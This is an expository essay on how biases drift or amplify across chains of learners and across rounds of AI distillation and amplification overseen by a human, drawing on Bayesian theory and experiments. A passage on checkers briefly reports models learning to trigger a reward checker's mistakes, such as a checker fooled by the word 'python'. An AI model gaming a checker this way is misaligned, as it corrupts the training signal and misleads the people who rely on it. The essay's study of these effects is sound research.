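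If the comparisons instead mislead 45% of the time, one that favours buses still leaves rail with a posterior of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.22), or 0.55. Learners who pick the more probable option therefore all pick rail, starting with the first to see a comparison, even though its prior is only 0.6. A prior of 0.56 would have the same effect. Learners who sample from the posterior settle at picking rail 60% of the time at either noise level.

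The learners in both chains start with the same mild leaning, but it vanishes in one chain and takes over completely in the other. Which happens depends on whether a typical data set is strong enough to overturn the prior. If it isn't, the hypothesis the prior favours always takes over, even if the prior favours it only slightly, whereas the size of the prior hardly matters when the data are strong enough.

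Many learners fall somewhere between sampling and always picking the most probable hypothesis. One model has the learner raise the posterior odds to some power before sampling, so that it chooses the likelier hypothesis more often. With 45% noise, squaring the odds moves the end point from 0.60 to 0.69, and raising them to the fifth power moves it to 0.85. With 10% noise, squaring the odds lowers the end point from 0.60 to 0.55.

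This distinction resolved a puzzle about language. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes simulations, run from the late 1990s onward, in which artificial learners of different designs passed a language down a chain. The first learners saw random pairings of signals and meanings, but a compositional language still emerged. Up to a limit, it emerged faster when each learner saw less of the language, because a learner can work out a regular form from other examples but has to hear an arbitrary word to learn it. The theorem for sampling learners seemed to contradict these results, since it implied that the amount of data should make no difference in the end and that languages could become strongly regular only if learners already had a strong preference for regularity.

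Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, showed that the conflict disappears if learners pick the most probable language. In their model, a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as verbs take different past-tense endings, so there are 256 possible languages. A language is fully regular if all four meanings share a class. The prior favours regularity only slightly, making a fully regular language 1.7 times as probable as a fully irregular one. Only four languages are fully regular, so together they have 2.3% of the prior probability.

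With 5% noise and ten examples per learner, those four languages make up 58% of the chain's long-run distribution. Their share rises to 70% with six examples and 84% with three. In the ten-example chain, a fully regular language is more than 4,000 times as probable as a fully irregular one. Dowman and colleagues add that the strength of the prior often made no difference to the result, and that its ranking of the languages mattered most. When they made some meanings more common than others, irregular forms survived mainly among the common ones, which turn up often enough for each learner to see the exception. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses.

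The same three researchers, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, extended the work in 2007. Their result, as summarised in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014), is that the chain exaggerates the prior as learners move from sampling hypotheses towards picking the most probable one, and does so most when each learner sees little data. A strong regularity in a language is therefore poor evidence that its speakers have a strong bias, and finding only weak evidence of bias in one learner gives little reason to expect a chain of such learners to stay close to where it began.

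A chain doesn't always exaggerate its learners' biases, as the 50/50 chain shows. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) also conclude that weak biases can build up into strong effects over repeated transmission, but that the opposite can also happen. They therefore conclude that learners' biases can't be inferred directly from the structure of their language.

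### Chains of people

Psychologists have tested the theory on people, using a task for which the psychologists already knew people's bias. A participant sees a horizontal bar, guesses the height of a corresponding vertical bar, and then sees the correct height. Over many trials, the participant learns a rule that links the two lengths. People's earliest guesses lean towards a rule in which the vertical bar's height increases linearly with the horizontal bar's length, and they need the least training to learn this kind of rule.

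In 2007 Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky arranged 288 students in 32 chains of nine. The first person in each chain learned from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Each later person learned from the test answers of the person before, without knowing the source of those answers. The researchers reported in a later paper that 28 of the 32 chains ended on a rising line, whatever the first person had seen. Three of the other four ended on a falling line. We would expect this result if people's prior put most of its weight on rising lines and a little on falling ones, but 32 chains are too few to measure the weights or to tell whether people sample a hypothesis or pick the most probable one.

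The later experiment tested the prediction about speed. All 15 chains began with a falling line and ran for up to eleven generations. In five chains, each person learned from four examples, and all five switched to a rising line, after one, three, five, six and ten generations. In another five, each person learned from 40 different examples, and two chains switched. In the last five, each person saw four examples ten times each, and again two chains switched. Repeating four examples thus preserved the falling line about as well as showing 40 different ones, perhaps because people misremember repeated examples slightly and so treat them as different. But with five chains in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

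A chain could reproduce a falling line for several generations and then switch to a rising one within one or two, whereas the bell-curve formula predicts a gradual drift. Griffiths and colleagues attribute these abrupt switches to a prior with separate peaks, which means learners are never likely to adopt the rules in between. An inherited belief that has looked stable for generations can therefore still disappear in the next one.

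Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2021), in *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, ran chains on a much larger scale, as part of 85 online experiments with 9,202 participants. One person saw a dot on an image and then marked its position from memory, and the next person saw the dot where the previous one had put it. For each image, about 500 chains began at random positions and ran for 20 steps. The dots were statistically indistinguishable from a random scatter after one step, but not from the second step onwards. Within about 20 steps their distribution had stopped changing, with dots on a triangle gathering near its edges and corners. A shared bias too small to detect after one step can thus become obvious after several, even if all participants remember equally accurately.

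Chains of animals behave in a similar way. Kirby and colleagues describe an experiment in which zebra finches learned an abnormal song and passed it from tutor to pupil, and the song quickly returned to the normal wild form. In this case, convergence to the prior was beneficial. It is harmful only if the prior is wrong, and a chain of learners with a good prior would correct bad initial data.

### What plays the part of the prior in amplification and distillation

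*Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* compares a learner's hypothesis to a trained model and each generation of speakers to one iteration of machine learning. In iterated amplification and distillation, the data would be the questions and final answers from the previous round. The prior would be everything else that shapes the new model, including its architecture, training method and starting weights. The theorem therefore fits the case where developers restart from the same pretrained model each round. If they continue from the previous round's weights, the chain has no fixed prior to converge to.

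Distillation may also be closer to choosing the most probable hypothesis than to sampling one. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts its weights to reduce error, can amount to searching for that hypothesis. In that case, a developer can't predict what a chain of successors will do just from how strongly the base model leans towards rail. The developer also needs to know how noisy the training answers are and how many of them bear on the question.

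A distillation run usually has thousands of examples, so on well-covered questions the learner's prior may have no visible effect over the five or ten rounds that a developer can run. But a model that sees only three answers about rural routes could lose what it inherited about them within a couple of rounds, just as irregular verbs survive only if people use them often. So a developer who checks for drift should look first at the topics that the training questions barely cover.

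The analogy between the theorem and amplification fails because the overseer, H, can add evidence that the model lacks. The theorem assumes that each generation's data come only from the previous learner's hypothesis, but in amplification they come from H's work with copies of the model. The learner's prior decides the outcome only if H passes on the copies' answers unchanged.

H's own habits also return in every round, as a prior does, but extra data affect them differently. In the earlier chain, learners estimated the cost of rail from 36 measurements with a prior centred on $90 million. If H habitually takes $1 million off whatever figure the copies supply, that chain settles at $81 million instead of $90 million. Doubling the measurements to 72 halves the weight of the learners' prior relative to the data, and the chain settles at $72 million. More training data protect an inherited answer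 against the learner's bias, but here they also preserve more of H's adjustment and weaken the prior's pull towards $90 million, which is all that limits how far the adjustments accumulate. After ten rounds the two chains would still be within $1 million of each other, at about $88 million.

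## Can new information in each round keep the chain tied to the truth?

Learners who see only each other's output end up at their prior, whatever the facts are. If buses really are cheaper to run than rail, showing every learner a fresh comparison from a real city could move them toward that fact. This can work very well or hardly at all, depending on what each learner receives from the one before.

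### What the previous learner passes on

Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, studied when knowledge accumulates along a chain of learners by varying whether learners see data from the world and what they receive from their predecessor. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, call the two versions with data from the world *data passing* and *posterior passing*. In data passing, the predecessor picks a hypothesis and generates examples from it. The next learner sees these mixed with real data and cannot tell them apart. In posterior passing, the predecessor passes on the probability of every hypothesis, and the next learner uses those probabilities as a prior when new data arrive from the world.

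These chains turn out differently in the transit example. As before, learners start with a probability of 0.6 for rail, and one comparison in ten is misleading. Buses are in fact cheaper, and the first learner sees one real comparison. The table gives the probability that a learner wrongly settles on rail.

| What each later learner receives | 1st learner | 5th | 10th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
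| One comparison from the predecessor | 22% | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| One from the predecessor and one real comparison | 22% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| The predecessor's full posterior and one real comparison | 22% | 1.9% | 0.13% | 0% |

With data passing, a learner at the end of a long chain does no better than one working alone from a single real comparison. The error rate settles at 24% whether each learner gets one comparison from its predecessor or ten.

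A learner's real comparison can be treated as part of its prior, because the posterior it forms from that comparison acts as the prior when the predecessor's data arrive. A chain settles at the beliefs its learners bring to it, which here are the conclusions a lone learner would reach. The argument is exact if everyone sees the same real data and approximate if each learner sees new data, which accounts for the gap between 22% and 24%. Earlier learners also saw other real comparisons, but most of that evidence is lost because it reaches the current learner only through one sampled hypothesis and a noisy example based on it.

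Posterior passing loses nothing. The tenth learner has in effect seen ten real comparisons, and the original prior has entered the calculation only once.

Beppu and Griffiths found the same contrast in people who had to learn a rule linking two quantities. Groups that passed on only examples did no better than single learners with data from the world, while groups that passed on their whole theory eventually learned the correct rule. Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objected to the broader conclusion that knowledge can accumulate only if people communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. Bryson argued that this would make it impossible to explain how people acquired the ability to communicate such beliefs.

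People usually pass on something between a few examples and everything they believe. Whalen and colleagues tested one such case with 927 participants, who decided which of eight blocks were "blickets". A machine lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time for any other block. Each person saw two, four or six of the blocks tested on the machine, and saw how the previous person had sorted all eight. When only two blocks were tested, the next five people in a chain made significantly fewer errors than the first person. But in most conditions the improvement soon levelled off, as the researchers' model predicted. Passing on a single best guess helped, but not enough to reach the truth on hard problems. Passing on a guess may have worked better than passing on data because participants knew that the sorting came from another person and could weigh it separately from their own evidence.

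Ordinary distillation looks more like data passing than posterior passing. The new model trains on final answers without the evidence behind them, and in the next round H combines the model's answers with any new facts H has found. A developer could get closer to posterior passing by recording every measurement with its source and giving the full record to each new team.

But posterior passing accumulates mistakes as efficiently as facts. If five learners in a row count the same misleading comparison as new evidence, the odds in favour of rail rise to nearly 90,000 to one. If the source misleads more than half the time, perhaps because the published accounts leave out maintenance, the learners become certain of the wrong answer.

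A chain can also resist drift without any new information, but this protects a false starting belief just as well as a true one. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that learners can preserve the original hypothesis indefinitely if each one sees slightly more examples than the last. The number of examples need only grow with the logarithm of the generation. For a chain that starts out favouring buses, their formula guarantees a 95% chance of still favouring buses at any later point if the first learner sees 29 comparisons, the tenth 43 and the hundredth 58.

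### Information in the questions

The world can also affect a chain through the subjects that learners have to talk about. The convergence theorem assumes that a language carries no expectations about which events are common. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop that assumption. They show that if each learner sees a representative sample of events, the chain approaches the average posterior that those events produce:

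π(h) ≈ Σ P(h | x) Q(x).

Here π(h) is the long-run probability of language h, Q(x) is the probability of seeing the set of events x, and P(h | x) is the probability a learner gives h after seeing those events but before hearing anyone describe them.

In their experiment, people learned made-up words for 36 squares that varied in size and shade, and each person's answers became the next person's lesson. The first person in every chain learned random words. In some chains the squares formed a small group and a large group, and in others a dark group and a light group. After 20 people, the words had come to follow the division in the chain's squares. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, the languages from the size chains scored 0.70 against a split by size and 0.08 against a split by shade. Those from the shade chains scored 0.07 against size and 0.70 against shade.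 With evenly spaced squares, both scores were close to zero. There were only two chains of each type, but the pattern was the same in both.

Nobody told these participants whether a word was right. Drawing training questions from real cities could similarly teach a model which distinctions matter, such as rural versus urban routes. But the model couldn't learn what rail costs from these questions, because a question about cost doesn't contain the answer.

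### When learners have different biases

So far every learner has had the same prior, but a developer might employ many overseers with different biases. Those biases may not average out. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of learners with different priors and found that the learners with the strongest biases had far more than their share of influence.

In one simulation, each learner heard ten sentences and produced ten for the next learner. Half the learners weakly expected 67% of sentences to follow a certain grammatical rule, and the other half strongly expected only 9% to follow it. The average expectation was 38%, but the chains settled at 27%. When learners combined their expectation with the ten sentences they heard, those with the strong expectation gave it about half the weight, and those with the weak one gave it less than a quarter. Learners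 with the weak expectation therefore moved towards those with the strong one much more than the reverse.

A small minority of biased learners can have a large effect. When 95% of learners had no preference and 5% strongly favoured the rule, sentences followed it almost 80% of the time, although the average prior for the rule was about 52%. When all the learners picked the most probable value instead of sampling, nearly all of them had adopted the rule by the hundredth generation.

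In Navarro and colleagues' other example, twelve jurors write their votes on a thin notepad, and each can read the previous vote from the indentations. Each juror leans 60% towards the plaintiff and treats the previous vote as 90% reliable. But all the jurors sat through the same trial, so the previous vote contains no new evidence. In the long run, jurors in such a chain vote for the plaintiff 67% of the time. If half the jurors instead ignore the notepad and lean 40% towards the plaintiff, the average leaning is 50%, but the share of votes for the plaintiff settles at 43%.

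OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, still describes the effect of mixed biases as an open question. In these simulations, though, people gain influence by ignoring others, whether or not they have a good reason to. An overseer who trusts a utility bill over the model's estimate pulls the chain towards the truth, but one who never changes their mind pulls it just as strongly in some other direction.

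### Filtering out bad answers

Developers often add information by rejecting a model's bad answers and training on the rest. Even if the model writes every answer, the choice of which to keep can depend on the facts.

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) analyse a chain in which learners pick the most probable hypothesis and a filter rules some out. They conclude that the chain concentrates on the hypothesis with the highest prior among those the filter allows, or at least on a local maximum. For example, if learners give rail a prior of 0.5, buses 0.3 and ferries 0.2, and the filter excludes rail, the chain ends with buses, even if ferries are the best choice.

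The proposition is too general, because the earlier chain of such learners, with 10% noise, split evenly between rail and buses. Ren and colleagues' result should hold best where the data are too weak to override the prior.

Ren and colleagues tested it on language models that learned from examples in their prompts, with no change to their weights. The models had to work out which objects switch on a light, then pass on new examples to the next generation. One object was called "screen", and the prompt included an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made the models more likely to guess that the screen's role was "off". They tried six strengths of this bias. When the examples gave little evidence, the bias grew in five of the six cases until the models were almost certain.

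They then added a check on whether each proposed rule explained the original eight examples. The model did this check in one version, and a program did it in the other. All eight examples fit both a rule that had the screen off and one that didn't.

| Model | No check | Model checks itself | Program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 4.8 explained, 70% off | 7.0 explained, 40% off | 7.7 explained, 80% off |
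| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 5.6 explained, 80% off | 6.6 explained, 95% off | 7.4 explained, 100% off |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 explained, 90% off | 7.0 explained, 60% off | 7.5 explained, 90% off |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 explained, 20% off | not tested | 6.5 explained, 30% off |

The program improved every model's rules but didn't reduce the bias in any of them, because it had no evidence about the screen. The biased guess happened to be correct in this test, but a harmful bias would have passed the same check.

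A filter aimed directly at the bias did better. In another experiment, GPT-style models invented acronyms over several generations, and Ren and colleagues measured the share that were common words, which language models tend to prefer. That share started between 10% and 50%. It ended between 44% and 98% without a filter, and between 22% and 50% when only uncommon acronyms could pass to the next generation.

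The last experiment did change the weights. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, wrote several answers to each prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training then favoured the best over the worst. The answers grew steadily longer over repeated updates. Asking the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but a stricter request made the answers much less helpful. These remedies worked because the researchers already knew which bias to look for, and they acknowledge that training can also amplify biases nobody has noticed.

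### A filter with its own bias

The person or model doing the filtering may also be wrong. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens then for linear regression, where a model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of its inputs. In each round the model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on what remains. The verifier has its own estimate of the weights, θ_c, and accepts items that are close enough to what θ_c predicts. If θₖ is the model's estimate after k rounds, then on average

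‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted items keeps growing, and the model then ends up at θ_c. It therefore inherits the verifier's bias in full, however accurate it was at the start. A stricter verifier gets it there sooner without changing where it ends.

Suppose rail costs $100 million and a model's estimates are right on average, with a typical scatter of $10 million. H forgets a $10 million item, so H thinks the cost is $90 million and accepts only estimates within $10 million of that. The accepted estimates average $92.8 million. If the next model's estimates scatter around that average and H filters them the same way, the average falls to $90.8 million, and then to $90.2 million in the third round. If H instead accepts anything within $20 million, the third-round average is $94.0 million, but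 it still moves toward $90 million in later rounds.

This bias can be hard to notice because filtering also removes random error. Yi and colleagues find that with a mildly biased verifier, the model improves at first, then levels off or gets worse, while with a strongly biased one it ends up worse than it began. The model reaches the truth only if the verifier is unbiased.

They saw similar behaviour in a small image generator that first trained on 500 handwritten digits. A separate model, the judge, rated how real each new digit looked, and the generator retrained on the top-rated 10%. After 40 rounds with a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker judges, the gains stopped early or reversed. The judge also rejected more of the digits that were harder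 to generate, which reduced variety.

Yi and colleagues' regression model has no prior of its own, so the verifier determines the result. In Ren and colleagues' account, the learner's prior determines the result within whatever the filter lets through. Taken together, these suggest that the overseer's biases should shape the model's answers on points the overseer can judge, and the model's own leanings should shape them on points the overseer can't. If H can check construction costs but not ridership, the same model could inherit H's mistakes about costs and keep its own about ridership.

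Even a perfect verifier can only select from what the model produces. Sheen and Zhou (2026) show in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that repeated retraining with an accurate verifier shrinks the initial error by a constant factor each round, if the verifier is strict compared with the random variation in the model's output. If the output varies too little, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already gets right, so retraining corrects less. Strictness can also make results worse when developers update only some of the model's weights. Errors in the frozen weights remain, and a very strict verifier may leave too few examples to train on.

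Training a model on rewards can make a checker's mistakes worse, because the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training in which an automatic check decides whether an answer earns a reward. Random mistakes by the checker mostly slowed learning. Wrong acceptances that a model could learn to trigger did far more damage. In one set of arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With one that rewarded answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that a checker's overall error rate poorly predicts which of these outcomes will follow.

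A verifier that works in the first round may also fail later. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model judging answers without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator, but only 17% from a strong one. This is a particular concern for amplification, where the answers H judges are supposed to keep improving.

### What counts as new information?

New information must depend on the facts in a way that the chain's existing answers do not. If rail cost $110 million instead of $100 million, a bill from a working line would show a different figure, but another estimate from H would be the same if H had no new evidence and forgot the same item.

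Switching to different models may add less information than it seems to. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Measurements and outcomes do depend on the world. But H still decides what to measure, and checking a construction bill won't reveal a mistake about maintenance. Outcomes are harder to select this way, because a city pays for maintenance whether or not anyone asked about it. However, they take time to arrive, and that delay was one of the original reasons for proposing amplification.

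Proofs are quicker, and a computer can check them, but they establish only the statement as written. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's review, a model trained on its most common answer to each problem, as long as a program called Lean could verify a proof of it. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way scored 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on the correct answers. Yet only 84.5% of the answers that passed the proof step were right, because a model first had to translate each one into formal language. If H states the wrong problem, a valid proof won't correct that mistake.

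For code, running the program supplies outside information, and how much this helps depends on how thorough the tests are. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) changed only the filter between training runs and found that the difference in results came from the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that actually work. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) adds that the outside signal has to persist. Without one, training a model on its own output tends to narrow the range of that output and reinforce the model's errors.

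The size of the bias also depends on how often new information arrives. Suppose distillation adds one point of bias per round, and H gives an unbiased measurement half the weight in the final answer. If H has a new measurement every round, the bias settles at 2 points. If H has one only every fifth round and otherwise passes on the model's answers, the bias moves between 6 and 10 points. In the experiments with faulty checkers, using a perfect checker on every tenth training step made a permanent plateau temporary, but preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step.

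A limited number of correct answers can help more if the overseer chooses carefully which questions to check. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. An overseer who can make only a few real measurements should therefore make them where the chain is most likely to be wrong, but those places are hard to identify if the overseer shares the chain's blind spots.

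## What does a single round of distillation do to a bias?

Whatever evidence H gathers, a new model has to learn from the resulting answers before the next round can begin. This training can copy a bias, exaggerate it or remove it. It can also pass on a trait that nobody reading the answers would notice.

### Best guesses and samples

Suppose rail and buses are each the better choice half the time, but H recommends rail in 70% of the training answers, and the model can't tell from a question which answer H will give. A model that always gives its best guess will say rail every time, while one that samples in proportion to the training answers will say rail 70% of the time. If we measure bias as the distance from an even split, H's bias is 20 points. The best-guess model increases it to 50, a gain of 2.5, and the sampling model keeps it at 20, a gain of 1.

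The best-guess model matches H's answer 70% of the time, but the sampling model only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A developer who picks the model that agrees with H most often will therefore pick the one that exaggerates H's bias.

Most questions contain some clues. If half of them have enough detail to reveal H's answer and the other half all look alike, the best-guess model recommends rail 85% of the time: 70% on the detailed questions and 100% on the vague ones. The next model also recommends rail 85% of the time, because every vague question now has the same answer, so the gain falls from 1.75 to 1. The size of the first jump depends little on the strength of H's bias. If H had recommended rail in only 51% of answers, the first model would still have recommended it about 75% of the time.

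Language models learn probabilities, and developers use a setting called temperature to control how these become answers. At temperature 1, a model samples in proportion to its probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the likeliest option. In between, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, as the learners between sampling and maximising do in the Bayesian chains. At a temperature of 0.9, a 70% preference for rail becomes 72% after one round. If every model learns from answers generated this way, and H passes them on unchanged, the preference reaches 92% after ten rounds. A temperature slightly below 1 can therefore keep compounding a bias, whereas a temperature of 0 may do all its damage in the first round.

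### The first measurements, in image labelling

Researchers call it bias amplification when a trained model shows a stronger association than its training data contain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it in models that label photographs. For each activity, they computed the share of pictures in which a woman or a man was doing it:

bias score = count(activity, gender) / count(activity, either gender).

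The change in bias is the score in the model's predictions for new photographs minus the score in the training data. Women made up about two-thirds of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions. The lean away from an even split roughly doubled, from about 17 percentage points to 34, which is a gain of about 2.

Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average score moved 5 points further in the direction the activity already leaned, and across 66 kinds of object it moved 3 to 4 points. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Activities that already leaned strongly, with a score above 0.7, moved further, by 7.2 points on average. The average increase can therefore be modest even when a few associations get much worse.

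Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the amplification by adjusting all the predictions together to keep each activity's gender ratio close to its ratio in the training data. On test images, this cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But like the filters that Ren and colleagues used, the method works only on a bias that is already known. It is also designed to produce a gain of 1, so even a perfect version would keep the bias already in the data.

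### When a shortcut is easier than the task

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created a bias they could control to study when models exaggerate it. They divided standard image collections into a positive and a negative class, then inverted some of the images, like photographic negatives. They inverted more of the negative class, so a model could predict the class to some extent from the inversion alone. Their measure takes the change, from the data to the model's predictions, in how often each group receives each label, counts it as positive if it strengthens the existing association, and averages the changes. If 70% of normal images and 30% of inverted ones are in the positive class, and the model labels 80% and 20% as positive, the amplification is 10 percentage points.

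The models did not amplify bias when the data had none. On the simpler images, they also did not amplify it when inversion determined the class completely, because such a bias could not grow any further. At levels between these extremes, the models consistently amplified the bias, by an amount that depended on whether the group or the class was easier to recognise. Early in training, the models relied on inversion and amplified the bias strongly. As they learned to recognise the objects, accuracy rose and amplification fell. When Hall and colleagues swapped the tasks, so that models had to detect inversion and the object was the misleading clue, the models weakened the bias early in training.

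They then blended two pictures into one, with one picture setting the class and the other the group. When the group picture was faint, training reduced the bias. As it became more visible than the class picture, training increasingly amplified the bias. In the transit example, a city's size is easier for a model to determine than whether rail would pay for itself. If H leans towards rail in large cities, a learner may turn this tendency into a rule.

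Using a bigger model doesn't reliably reduce amplification. Amplification was high in small networks, fell as they grew, and then rose again in the largest, even though accuracy kept improving with depth and width. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks can learn only the easy clue, whereas large ones learn both clues and use the easy one to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification, but very small training sets also produced little, probably because the models hadn't learned the association at all. Amplification also depended on the strength of the penalty on large weights, and the setting with the least amplification didn't have the best accuracy. A developer who tunes distillation only for accuracy could therefore get a higher gain than necessary.

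### What later theory and measures changed

These results are dated and come from image classifiers. In later theoretical work, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) analyses ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It finds that one model trained on several groups together can amplify bias beyond what separate models for each group would show, even if the groups are equally large and no misleading correlation links them to the labels. Giving rural and urban routes equal space in the training questions therefore doesn't guarantee a gain of 1.

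*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) links the amplification of bias to particular scoring mistakes. It studies automated scoring of students' answers, where the bias is the gap between the shares of English learners and other students who receive high scores. A model widens this gap if it wrongly lowers more of the learners' scores and wrongly raises more of the other students' scores. Suppose human markers give high scores to 60% of the other students and 40% of the learners. If the model wrongly raises the scores of 6% of the other students and lowers those of 2%, and wrongly raises the scores of 2% of the learners and lowers those of 6%, the shares become 64% and 36%. The gap grows from 20 points to 28, which is 1.4 times as large.

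The same arithmetic limits how much one round can change the gap between groups. If a distilled model disagrees with its training answers on 1% of questions in each group, each group's rate can shift by at most 1 percentage point and the gap by at most 2. But this limit applies to each round separately, so ten rounds of 1% errors could widen the gap by 20 points if the errors all pushed it in the same direction.

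Measures of bias amplification built for labels don't work on written text. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) proposes a measure for image captions that compares a model's captions with the human captions the model learned from and indicates where the amplification comes from. Older caption measures could fail to separate a model's bias from what was in the picture, or gave results that depended on which second language model encoded the sentences.

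Extreme skew can also make a bias harder to measure. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reports that when the bias in the training data rose from 90% to 99%, the variance of an earlier measure rose above 850, while a new measure rose steadily from 0.27 to 1.08. A loop that amplifies its bias moves towards such data, so a developer could become unable to measure the bias just as it becomes severe.

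### Why calibration keeps a loop stable

Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* derives a guarantee from the difference between picking the most likely label and sampling one. Their hypothetical example is a dataset of photographs of female healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, with twice as many labelled "nurse" as "doctor". A model that always picks the most likely label calls every new photograph "nurse", and these labels are added to the next training set. A model that samples its labels calls two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse", which preserves the original ratio.

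They call a training method consistently calibrated if, however biased the labels are, the model's predictions have the same bias on average to within some small amount δ. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the bias never moves further from its original level than

δ × (m + k) / m.

This limit is the fixed point c/(1 − g) of the simple recurrence, where c is the new bias per round, δ, and the gain g is the model's share of the new labels, k/(m + k). The limit is 2δ when the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ when it supplies 80%.

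A model that has learned the right probabilities and samples from them is calibrated automatically. Some best-guess classifiers also behave this way if they fit their training data almost perfectly. For example, a classifier could label an ambiguous photograph by copying the label of the most similar training photograph. It never samples, but about two-thirds of the labels it copies are "nurse". Researchers have conjectured that this happens more widely but haven't proved it for neural networks in general.

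Bias grew much more in the second image experiment in *Data Feedback Loops* than in the first. In the first, half of the training images were dogs. After 90 rounds with the model supplying 80% of new labels, the share of images labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points, and accuracy had improved. The second used photographs from the collection in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification, limited to activities where about 70% of the people were women. The first model already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 more rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. With δ at 20 points, the guarantee was useless, because even the 50% case allowed a rise from 70% to an impossible 110%.

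In the second experiment, the first training run raised the bias by 20 points, and the next 16 rounds together added at most 7. A developer who only compared each model with its predecessor, without first comparing the first model with the human answers, would miss most of this amplification.

The guarantee also depends on where the human answers come from. In amplification, only answers that H reaches without consulting the model count towards m. An answer that H writes after reading three biased summaries may count partly towards k. Calibration also preserves H's own bias, so at best the gain is close to 1.

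### Retraining on a model's own predictions

Distillation can also shrink a bias. In self-distillation, a model's predictions become the training targets for a new model of the same design. Developers had noticed that the new model often does better than the original on unseen examples, even though it has received no new information. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explained how this can happen.

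Their learner fits a curve to some data points. It may miss the points by a small average squared error, ε, and among all the curves that fit this well it picks the one with the lowest penalty. The penalty might measure how much the curve wiggles. The chosen curve is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, from broad trends to fine wiggles. Each pattern j has a number dⱼ, which is larger if the penalty tolerates the pattern more easily. Each round of training multiplies the weight of pattern j by

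dⱼ / (dⱼ + c),

where c is a positive number that depends on ε and the current targets. Every factor is below 1, so every pattern shrinks, but those with small d shrink fastest. If c is 1, a broad pattern with a d of 9 keeps 90% of its weight in each round and a fine one with a d of 1 keeps 50%. After five rounds they have 59% and 3% left. In the full theory, c rises from round to round because the targets shrink, so later rounds remove even more.

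The main theorem shows that the gap between patterns grows at least exponentially. If dₖ is larger than dⱼ, then after t rounds of training the share of pattern k that remains, divided by the share of pattern j that remains, is at least

[(r − 1 + d_min/dⱼ) / (r − 1 + d_min/dₖ)]ᵗ.

Here d_min is the smallest d, and r is the typical size of the original targets divided by √ε, the error the learner is allowed to make. The expression in square brackets is above 1. The bound holds for a limited number of rounds, and for more rounds when ε is smaller. Eventually the targets become so small that a flat line at zero fits them within the allowed error, and the solution collapses to that line.

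Fine patterns often contain noise, so the first rounds tend to reduce overfitting. Later rounds remove real structure, and the model underfits. Mobahi and colleagues fitted a model to 11 noisy points from a sine wave. The fit improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after four rounds. In neural networks trained on two standard image collections, accuracy on new images also rose at first and then declined over more than ten rounds, while accuracy on the original training labels fell. The theorem covers only this kind of regression, though the networks also showed the pattern with the usual loss function for classification.

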